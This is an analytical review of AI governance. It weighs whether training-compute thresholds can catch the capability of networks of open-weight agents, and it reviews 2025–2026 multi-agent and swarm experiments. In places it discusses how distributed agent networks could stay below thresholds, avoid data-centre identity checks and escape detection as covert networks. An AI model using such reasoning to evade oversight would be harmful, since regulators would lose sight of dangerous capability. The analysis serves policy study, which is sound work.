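Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the data slightly weaken Ord's worry that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷. The two nearly agree on how much extra inference this would take. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, a thousandfold reduction in training compute would need about 16,000 times more inference, close to Ord's 10,000. They differ on how long additional inference keeps improving results. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off in every period, but also that newer models can generally use more tokens before they do. Ord accepts that current techniques reach a plateau and thinks companies are already delaying it. OpenAI's o3, for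 example, could use 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

For networks, the main gap in this evidence is that Ruiloba Portilla studied single runs and left out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a filter keeps the best. A network can do this easily. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two results that are closer to this case. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many samples helped about as much as five times more training. On a programming benchmark, a thousand times more inference replaced more than a hundred times more training. In both fields a verifier can often identify the right answer, and there is no comparable estimate for tasks without a verifier.

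Hardware also limits the trade. Ord points out that if each task uses a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Ten thousand agents would then do only as much work as a hundred did before. Ord therefore expects open-weight models to matter somewhat less if performance comes to depend on inference, because free weights are worth less when running them is the main cost. He makes an exception for someone who needs very good results on only a few tasks, such as gathering information about chemical or biological weapons. A network might also spread the cost over many owners, which would further weaken his general point.

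Some evidence suggests that the gap is growing. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of capability falls by a factor of about 73 a year. At that rate, a task that costs 25 times too much today would become affordable in about nine months. But part of the fall comes from better base models, so not all of it is a non-model gain. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

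### The base model as a ceiling

Heim and Koessler accept that models can improve after pretraining, and cite estimates that these improvements can match the effect of five to twenty times more training compute. They still defend thresholds because if a new technique improves every model, the ones trained with the most compute should stay ahead. Some techniques also work better on larger models, which would widen the lead. They therefore expect post-training improvements to be incremental, and think they are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

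This supports their case for thresholds as a first filter. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only cheap duties that a regulator can later withdraw, while costly or permanent duties should wait for test results. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how harmful each platform is.

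Heim and Koessler also want the first measure to be hard to manipulate. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much weaker, but it is harder to cut the model's training compute without weakening it. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code, whereas testing capability may require access to the model.

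Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a threshold can give regulators early warning of new dangers. The leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first, even if smaller models reach the same level later. This helps with networks only if regulators use the warning to prepare for the open-weight models that follow.

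Some of Ruiloba Portilla's results support the idea of a ceiling. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one had about nine times more training compute. The larger model scored higher at every level of inference, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token. But on tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests, and dangerous tasks are likely to be hard.

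Goemans and colleagues raise the same objection to their own argument. Many of the best-known successes of scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which suggests that the base model still matters most. They reply that even if the most capable systems always depend on the most capable models, improvements outside the model give more people capabilities that were recently out of reach, and some of those people may be dangerous.

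The reply is persuasive, but it implies that networks of open-weight agents give more people access to existing capabilities without raising the highest level of capability. If a danger comes from more people reaching a known level of capability, regulators have already had a chance to study that capability in stronger models. They may still be unable to do much about it, because nobody can withdraw open weights after release.

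The filter defence has a weakness when applied to networks. It works best when a threshold catches too many models, because later tests can clear the harmless ones. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, that model may never reach those tests. Heim and Koessler suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. That would cover a gain equivalent to five or ten times more training, but not the hundredfold gain that Pistillo and Villalobos consider possible.

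### Training compute as a weak proxy

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects to thresholds on broader grounds. Hooker, who then led the research group at the AI developer Cohere, argues that a fixed threshold makes sense only if the link between compute and risk is stable and someone can say at what level of compute the danger begins, and concludes that neither condition holds.

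Hooker's evidence on the first point comes partly from a public leaderboard, where the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent over two years. Hooker attributes this kind of progress to better data and to techniques such as instruction tuning, tool use and document retrieval, many of which add little training compute. A new architecture could change the relationship between compute and capability again, as convolutional networks did for image recognition. Two models with equal training compute can also pose different risks if only one has had safety training.

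The leaderboard figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they group models by size. A developer can train a small model on much more text, and a threshold would count the extra computation. Ruiloba Portilla finds that many developers do this. Models have shrunk by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute. Some of the progress in small models therefore comes from training compute.

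Hooker's second point is harder to answer. No legislator has shown that a particular danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the revoked executive order's lower threshold for biological models by a factor of six, yet Hooker sees no clear sign that such models pose more risk than earlier ones. Anyone who proposed a limit on the number of agents in a network would face the same problem and have less data.

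Hooker's essay lists agent networks as one item among many. Many products pass their input through several models in sequence, and the rules did not specify whether to add up the training compute of all of them, or how to treat agents that use tools or interact with one another. The list also includes ensembles, document retrieval and small models trained on the output of larger ones. A special rule for agent networks would not address the other items.

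Better algorithms have a similar effect without any network. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13. At the central rate, developers need a tenth of the training compute to reach the same performance after about 28 months. This saving equals what one technique for trading training compute against inference compute typically achieves, and it applies to every new model.

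Fixed thresholds also cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Regulators could end up examining many ordinary models while more capable ones stay below the threshold.

Similarly, the policy writer Dean Ball calls thresholds a poor tool for policymakers in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He also reports a small example of progress without a larger model. Researchers added a geometric method for proving theorems to DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, and it solved 27 of 30 olympiad problems instead of 25.

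Ball also notes that other rules depend on compute thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses proposals that would make data centres verify their customers' identities. To spare ordinary customers, the proposals apply only above a certain amount of compute. A vetoed California bill, for example, would have required the check only when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The ten thousand agents in the earlier calculation needed the equivalent of only 37 H100s at peak speed, so a data centre hosting all of them would probably not have had to check. If thresholds fail for models, some of the rules about hardware may therefore fail too. Ball has since proposed, with Ketan Ramakrishnan, that governments regulate the companies that develop AI instead.

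Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, since a first filter does not need to be precise. Hooker would prefer thresholds that move with each year's models and an index of several measures, and Cohere makes similar recommendations. An index that included performance might identify a strong open-weight model trained with little compute, but it would not measure what a team of such models can do unless someone had tested them as a team.

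### Four disputes of fact

*Do teams exceed their members?* Tomašev and colleagues' argument depends on the answer being yes, at least for some tasks that matter. Someone who believes in a ceiling can accept that teams are faster and more reliable, but not that they regularly do what would otherwise require a stronger base model. A fair test gives a single agent the same tools and the same total inference as the team. Otherwise the team may win only because it used more resources.

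The answer depends partly on how close open-weight models are to being able to do a dangerous task. If the best models are several generations behind what the task requires, a network would have to close a larger gap than most published compute trade-offs allow. If they are close, a modest gain could be enough. If one can already do the task alone and was trained with less compute than the threshold, the threshold has failed even without a network, as Hooker's argument would predict.

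*Is scattered hardware enough?* Ord says that inference is easier than training to distribute across sites, and expects this to make data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective. The difference is clearest when each site can run a whole copy of the model. A large model may not fit on home machines, and splitting it between sites means sending data between them for every token. If useful networks turn out to need data centres, regulators will still have few sites to monitor.

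*Would anything else reveal a network?* Goemans and colleagues consider having cloud companies look for unusual patterns of inference, but doubt that dangerous uses would stand out for long as heavy inference becomes common. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring for a managed market in which every agent has a registered identity and a known owner, but people running a covert network would have no reason to join such a market. Payments, network traffic or the effects of the agents' actions might still reveal a covert network. The easier a network is to detect by such means, the less it matters that training thresholds miss it.

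## How much a team of agents adds to one agent

A team of copies of one model gains only a limited amount by pooling answers, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. A team can also divide a task into parts, and the gain then depends on how well the task divides and how much effort coordination takes. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured both effects, mostly in teams of fewer than 30 agents. The gains were small on average, large on a few kinds of task and negative on others.

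### Effective team size

Suppose N agents answer the same question and then vote. Let X be 1 if an agent is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each agent is right with probability p, X has variance p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between any two agents' values of X, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together.

The share of agents that are right is the average of the Xs, and its variance measures how much luck remains after pooling. To find it, add the N individual variances to the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is r × p(1 − p), and divide by N²:

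variance of the average = p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

A team of M independent agents would have a variance of p(1 − p) / M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective team size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they sample people in clusters, because people in the same cluster tend to give similar answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) apply this correction to language models in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

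Even a modest correlation greatly reduces a large team's effective size. At r = 0.1, 1,000 agents supply as much evidence as 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10, independent ones. At r = 0.5, they supply as much as about 2 independent agents. As N grows, the effective size approaches a limit of 1/r, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 at r = 0.1 raises it only from 9.91 to 9.99.

Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time. A majority of 1,000 independent agents would almost never be wrong. With an effective size of 10, the majority would be right about 74 percent of the time, and with an effective size of 2, about 61 percent, hardly better than one agent. These two figures come from a normal approximation, which is rough for such small numbers. If each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, pooling lowers accuracy, and a majority of 1,000 independent agents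 would almost always be wrong.

The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated. It applies to teams that vote or average their answers, but not to teams that divide the work or that need only one success and have a verifier to recognise it. The value of r also depends partly on the questions. When a test mixes easy and hard questions, agents that never communicate still look correlated, because they all pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones.

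### Teams that answer the same question

In 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements showing that people pulling a rope together each contributed less as the group grew, which is now called the Ringelmann effect. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked for a similar pattern in teams of up to 30 agents. Most of the agents ran on open-weight Qwen, Llama and Ministral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some ran on a Qwen model with 32 billion.

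The agents answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Hard and GPQA Diamond, and arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the other agents' answers before each revision. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer, presented as if it came from a teammate. In the placebo condition, it saw answers to unrelated questions.

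Bertalanič and Fortuna measured effective team size mainly by the variety of the final answers. It is 1 when all the agents agree and 30 when 30 agents give 30 different answers. They then allowed the correlation to change with team size, as r = cN^(−β), which turns the formula above into:

N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The exponent β determines which of three regimes a team is in. When β is 0, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call a hard ceiling. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but only about as fast as N^β. At β = 0.25, doubling the effective size takes 16 times as many agents. When β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

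For every debating team of the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, effective size had a hard ceiling of about 1.2 on both multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on the arithmetic problems. Thirty agents that read one another's answers therefore produced barely more variety than one. Without debate, the arithmetic teams were in the middle regime and reached an effective size of about 6, but much of that variety came from different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured which agents were right instead of what they answered, they found a hard ceiling in every condition.

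Their explanation is that agents conform to the majority. Suppose an agent with a minority answer has a probability α of switching each time it reads a majority answer. If it reads k such answers in each of t rounds, it keeps its answer with probability (1 − α)^(kt). Disagreement therefore shrinks as kt grows, and adding agents does not restore it. Tests with different combinations of k and t broadly confirmed this, although less well with only one round of revision.

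Conformity can also help. In arithmetic debates among ten agents, changes from a wrong answer to a right one were about 18 times as common as the reverse. But once a team had converged on a wrong answer, no method of counting votes could correct it. After debate, all 30 agents gave the same wrong answer to 48 percent of the GPQA questions, compared with 11 percent in the placebo condition.

Debate and self-correction produced accuracies within two percentage points of each other on all three tests. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from about 10 percent to 26 percent with debate and 28 percent with self-correction. The gain came from looking at the problem again, which a single agent can do.

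Mixing model families helps because models from different families make somewhat different mistakes. In a large team split equally among three families, about two thirds of all pairs combine different families, so the average correlation falls towards the lower value for those pairs. The table compares debating teams that used only Qwen with teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral.

| Test | Fitted ceiling, one family | Fitted ceiling, three families | Measured at 30 agents, one family | Measured at 30 agents, three families |
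|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.18 | 1.86 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.74 | 2.85 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.24 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

Mixing families improves results, but the measured gains are smaller than the fitted ceilings suggest. β also stays at 0, so mixing raises the ceiling without removing it. Adding more families would help less and less, because the correlation between families also limits the gain. In these experiments, agreement was 0.82 between agents from the same family and 0.76 between agents from different families, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. At 0.76, even a team in which every agent came from a different family would have an effective size of only about 1.3.

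The fitted law predicts well within the range that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested. For the main model, they fitted it to teams of two, three and five agents, and it predicted the results for teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5.5 percent. A simpler version with a constant correlation had an error of 8.3 percent, so most of the accuracy comes from the older formula. The extra exponent matters mainly for the arithmetic teams that did not debate.

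A team with a low effective size can still perform well. The 32-billion-parameter model had lower ceilings than its 7-billion-parameter relative on all three tests. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 87 percent of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly alone, and five copies of it had an effective size of 1.02 after debate. Agents that are usually right will usually agree, so extra copies of such a model add little, but the model also has less room to improve.

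### Teams that divide a task

Agents in a network would use tools and work on different parts of a task, so voting on exam questions is a poor model of what they do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Google and MIT, tested this kind of work. It compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total amount of reasoning, which makes this close to a fair test of whether teams do better.

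The teams differed in how their members communicated. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct communication between agents.

On a financial analysis benchmark, centralised teams succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, independent teams succeeded 17.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.8 percent for single agents, a relative loss of 70.0 percent. Every other kind of team also did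 worse than a single agent there.

The records of these runs suggest why. To make one item in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item, all in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do.

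Teams performed closer to single agents on the other four benchmarks. Decentralised teams gained 9 percent on web research and 6 percent on office tasks, again in relative terms. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by 2 to 15 percent. The average effect across all six benchmarks and all kinds of team was −0.3 percent. Results varied so much that this average would be a poor guide to any particular task, including a dangerous one.

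Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of a task set. Above that level there is less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordination remains. There are clear exceptions. Decentralised teams improved on single agents at the office tasks, where single agents already scored 62.9 percent. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks to complete through a computer's command line, centralised teams did 19 percent worse than single agents, even though single agents scored only 34.4 percent. In the statistical model, the term that links single-agent accuracy to the number of agents also loses significance when Kim and colleagues account for all their data coming from just six benchmarks.

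In Kim and colleagues' best-known figures, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the orchestrator catching mistakes before they reach the final result. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, and do not count failed tasks. Single agents failed 53 percent of tasks overall, independent teams 63 percent and centralised teams 54 percent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams about as often. An orchestrator still seems worth having, but the difference between the two kinds of team is far smaller in failed tasks than in error amplification.

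Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, which uses only the base model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 percent. The full model is better at ranking the options. It picked the best option, whether a single agent or a particular kind of team, for 87 percent of held-out configurations.

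Because the team and the single agent had equal budgets, the gain on financial analysis did not come simply from more computation. But a fixed budget also means that each extra agent leaves less reasoning for the others, and Kim and colleagues conclude that each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. A network where every new agent brings its own machine could avoid this limit, because its total budget grows with the team, although its agents would still have to spend time reading one another's messages.

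All nine models were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the frontier. In a small additional test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed models of different strengths. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the strong model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. Diversity reduces shared errors, but adding weaker models to get it can make a team worse overall.

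### Parallel agents that write software

Newer models make a better test of what a team adds, and by November 2026 commercial coding tools could start teams of agents on request. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) asked agents to build whole programs from scratch. An agent in OpenAI's Codex either worked alone or could hand parts of the job to up to 20 subagents at once. Hidden tests measured how much of the program worked.

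On randomly chosen tasks, adding subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. When Lyu and colleagues compared a single agent with a team at equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain can be detected only across many tasks. In a smaller trial with Anthropic's Claude Code, the gain was about 5 points on one benchmark, and there was none on the other.

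Some of the team's gain came from checking. On the atlas task, which involves rebuilding a database tool, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped once its own tests passed, but it passed only 47 percent of the hidden tests. A team passed 77 percent. When Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to examine the original program thoroughly before starting, the single agent passed 75 percent. A single agent running the newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 percent without that instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

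Lyu and colleagues conclude that teams help less as models improve. On 16 hard tasks, the average gain from using a team fell from 8.8 points to 6.0 and then to 2.8 over three generations of the model. But on the ten of these tasks that were in their random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points over the same generations. The trend is uncertain because there are so few tasks and results vary so much between runs.

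The comparison at equal cost can also change when agents work for much longer. Lyu and colleagues told agents to work on three hard tasks until a time limit, which was up to 20 hours for a single agent. At equal cost, the single agent led early, but its progress slowed and the team overtook it late in the run on two of the three tasks. The team's lead was clear only on delta, a tool for viewing changes to files.

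Teams do better late in a run partly because a long conversation can leave an agent stuck on the same small problem. Clearing a single agent's conversation every three hours, while keeping its code, made it progress faster at first on all three tasks. Teams also divided their programs more neatly. On delta, the older model working alone put all 7,728 lines of code in one file, while its team used 22 files. A single agent can also start fresh conversations and split its code into files, so the late advantage doesn't necessarily require a team.

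On the third task, a compiler called solar, the team finished about 20 points behind. Its main agent had added an error check that rejected a pattern found in ordinary programs, and none of the 27 tests it ran afterwards included that pattern. In a separate trial, subagents each wrote one library for a programming language. The result failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed, and 69 of those failures involved a connection between the libraries and the core that no agent had been assigned to build. A network with owners in many places would also have to manage such gaps, probably with less oversight.

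### Whether a weak model can make a strong team

If good organisation could make up for a weak model, even small open-weight models might become dangerous in large numbers. The 2026 evidence on this is mostly negative. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three, five and seven agents on Terminal-Bench. The larger teams had separate agents for exploring, solving, testing and approving the work.

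| Base model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.7% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

GPT-5-mini gained about 5 points with five agents but lost most of that gain with seven, largely because the bigger team ran out of time. GPT-5-nano, the weaker model, stayed close to 10 percent at every team size, while its costs rose several-fold. Sander and colleagues did not hold computation equal across team sizes, so the weaker model did not improve even though its larger teams used more computation.

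The five-agent team completed 71.5 percent of the tasks when it ran on a much stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Replacing the base model added about 37 points, seven times as much as the best team had added to GPT-5-mini. This supports the view that the base model sets a ceiling, at least for small teams.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar pattern with open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Up to eight agents took turns in a discussion, each reading all the earlier turns. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse as more agents joined, while those with 70 or 72 billion generally improved at first and then declined.

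Longer discussions might have caused the decline, so Li and colleagues added neutral filler text to make every discussion equally long. On abstract algebra questions, the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy still rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. These percentages are based on 17 questions asked three times, so the rise amounts to six more correct answers out of 51 and the fall to four fewer. The pattern appears in enough subjects to be plausible, but any estimate of the best team size for a single subject is little more than a guess.

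The arithmetic results from the Ringelmann experiments are a partial exception. A model with only 7 billion parameters nearly tripled its accuracy from 10 percent because its wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, so the right answer could win with a small share of the votes. Voting doesn't help in this way on tasks that take many steps, since an agent that fails halfway leaves nothing useful to vote on.

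These results and Kim and colleagues' figure of 45 percent suggest that teams help most in a middle range, where a model can do the parts of a task but often fails at the whole. The limits of that range probably vary by task. An open-weight model that almost never succeeds at a dangerous task probably wouldn't become competent by joining a small team of its copies, but one that succeeds a third of the time might improve a lot if the task divides well, as the financial analysis did.

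### Larger teams, longer runs and dangerous tasks

None of these experiments combines open-weight models, tools and a very large number of agents.

| Study | Base models | Largest team | Length of work | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Mostly open-weight, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 30 | Three rounds of answers | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Closed | 9 | Up to about 44 turns on average | Yes |
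| Lyu and colleagues | Closed | 20 subagents at once | Up to 20 hours | Yes |
| Sander and colleagues | Closed | 7 | Until a task's time limit | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Open-weight, 7 to 72 billion parameters | 8 | Three rounds of discussion | No |

The effective-size formula works for any number of agents if r is known, but r could change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna advise anyone who uses more than 30 agents to measure r again. They expect tools, different roles and verifiers to lower the correlation, because agents that receive different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they deliberately left all of these out of their experiments. They cite earlier work on larger teams by Qian and colleagues, in which the gains levelled off beyond 1,000 agents, and Lyu and colleagues cite a 2026 system called Agensh that scales to 1,024.

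Kim and colleagues leave open whether large groups of agents might develop their own specialists and hierarchies, or whether communication would overwhelm them first. Most of the agents in these experiments also ran on general-purpose models, but developers have begun to train models to work as swarms.

The length of a test also matters, because a network could run for months. The late reversals in Lyu and colleagues' study show that a short test can rank a single agent and a team in the wrong order. Longer runs give a team more chances to find new approaches, but also to break work it had already finished.

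These benchmarks also don't measure dangerous capability, apart from some security exercises in Terminal-Bench. A team of agents could do better or worse than one agent on harmful tasks, because those tasks differ from one another in structure, just as financial analysis differs from PlanCraft. Agents can easily divide up a search for flaws in a large body of software, but an intrusion is much harder to divide when every step depends on the one before.

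## Search and shared work on tasks that can be checked

If a team of agents decides by vote and only one in a thousand finds the right answer, the other 999 outvote it. With a verifier, the team can keep that one answer and discard the failures. Tasks with a reliable verifier that takes little compute to run are therefore the most favourable to large networks.

### One success is enough

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is:

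P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, 1,000 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 have about a 99 percent chance. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes roughly 3/p attempts. A model that succeeds a tenth as often needs ten times as many attempts, so extra copies can replace a better model on tasks that can be checked.

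The attempts may not need much computation. If each of the 5,000 attempts took a million tokens, the ten thousand agents in the earlier example could write them all in under three hours. Generating those tokens would take about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/27,000 of the EU threshold.

A developer could easily miss such an ability when testing a model. At p = 0.001, 100 attempts all fail about 90 percent of the time. A hundred failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

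A good verifier can confirm a proof that is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several proof-checkers.

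An even clearer example of scale came in September, when about ten thousand agents running an unreleased OpenAI model worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, put the output at about 130 billion tokens, or about 41 tokens a second for each agent. At that speed, a single agent would have needed about a century to produce as much.

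Even if the model had a trillion active parameters, writing those tokens would have taken only 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 3 percent of the EU threshold, though reading would add to this. OpenAI still put the run's cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and the model was more capable than anything the company had released.

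It is also hard to tell how many of the ten thousand agents the problem needed. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, posted Lean-checked proofs for two related systems of fluid equations, having worked as a pair with commercial coding agents.

### Where the formula fails

Repeated attempts don't help if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0. This is the usual objection to large networks of weak models. But a modest number of failures can't show whether p is 0 or just very small.

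The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model share blind spots, which reduce a team's effective size. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 0.001 because it succeeds one time in a hundred on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. A thousand attempts at a randomly chosen task then have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success, not the 63 percent the formula gives. Five thousand attempts do hardly any better, because a thousand are enough to solve almost every task the model can solve.

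Agents that read one another's work can become even more alike. *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents with a shared memory abandon their own ideas once one of them finds a better solution. In the paper's system, most agents start with an empty conversation and see only the work they are building on. An orchestrator sees everything and decides where each new agent should start.

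Virk and colleagues tried this on a program that speeds up text generation. After about 12 hours, SwarmResearch had made generation 4.58 times faster than the plain method, compared with 2.26 times for a system with shared memory and 1.80 times for a single long-running agent. But accuracy fell from 65.8 to 60.6 percent, and the biggest gain came from processing several texts at once, which existing software already does. The result still shows that separate starting points can lead agents to an approach the others missed.

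An unreliable verifier does more damage as p gets smaller. If it wrongly accepts a share f of the failures and always accepts a success, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If each attempt is right with probability p = 0.001 and the verifier passes a wrong answer with probability f = 0.01, only about one accepted answer in 11 is right. Five thousand attempts would produce about five correct answers and 50 wrong ones that also passed, and more attempts would not improve the ratio. To be useful, the verifier has to accept wrong answers at a much lower rate than the agents produce correct ones.

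Scientific experiments rarely offer a verifier that good. In *GitSwarm*, Shah, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve the design of a small language model. A quick test on 128 examples ranked five of 12 pairs of designs in the wrong order, while a test on 512 examples misranked only one. The quick test had also led a worker to reject the design that eventually won. In the SwarmResearch project, an agent reported a faster sampling method and gave a plausible explanation, but neither held up when Virk and colleagues repeated the measurement.

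A slow or expensive verifier also limits the network. Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, gave off-the-shelf coding agents a broad research area and told them to make progress without stopping. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs that the researchers estimate would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. If an expert needed an hour to check each of 5,000 attempts, the work would take two and a half years full-time, and adding agents would only add to the unchecked attempts.

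### Saving partial work

Repeated attempts are wasteful on long tasks because each one starts from nothing. If a task has ten sequential steps and an agent gets each one right 10 percent of the time, it completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts on average. If a verifier can check each step and the agents save every step that passes, each step takes ten tries on average, so the whole task takes about a hundred. The network can then complete a task that would otherwise take an unrealistic number of attempts, even though the agents themselves have not improved.

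Shah and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built GitSwarm in October 2026. It saves work in this way without a central planner, using Git, the software programmers use to keep successive versions of their code. All the agents run the same model and have no fixed roles. Each agent reads the shared repository, chooses an earlier version to start from and decides what would be most useful. It then publishes one new version, nominates an existing one as the final answer, or stops if it has nothing to add.

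Every new version must list the earlier contributions that informed it, even those on separate branches. A later worker can therefore combine ideas from competing approaches and see where they came from. Workers also post what they are doing, and about one in six on the programming tasks stopped after finding that another worker had done equivalent work. Ordinary software starts the workers and checks that each contribution follows the rules, but not that it is correct. When the budget runs out, the version with the most nominations wins.

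*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes a looser arrangement for a physics search, in which eighteen agents shared a message board and chose their own roles. They were told to devote about one post in five to criticising another agent's claim.

GitSwarm's best result was on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. On 50 tasks it scored 79.4 percent, compared with 65.1 percent for a single agent that Shah and colleagues kept telling to continue, using a similar amount of computation. The single agent hardly improved with more time, while GitSwarm rose from 73.1 percent with 100 worker sessions to 79.4 percent with 500, although the gains shrank and each worker had more to read as the repository grew. GitSwarm's lead over the single agent is larger than most of the gains Lyu and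 colleagues found when agents built programs in teams, but it fits their observation that single agents slow down late in a long run.

On 30 proof problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, GitSwarm solved 28 with 20 sessions and all 30 with 40. This result is weaker evidence for shared work because independent attempts with a perfect verifier (best-of-N) also solved all 30 and used fewer tokens.

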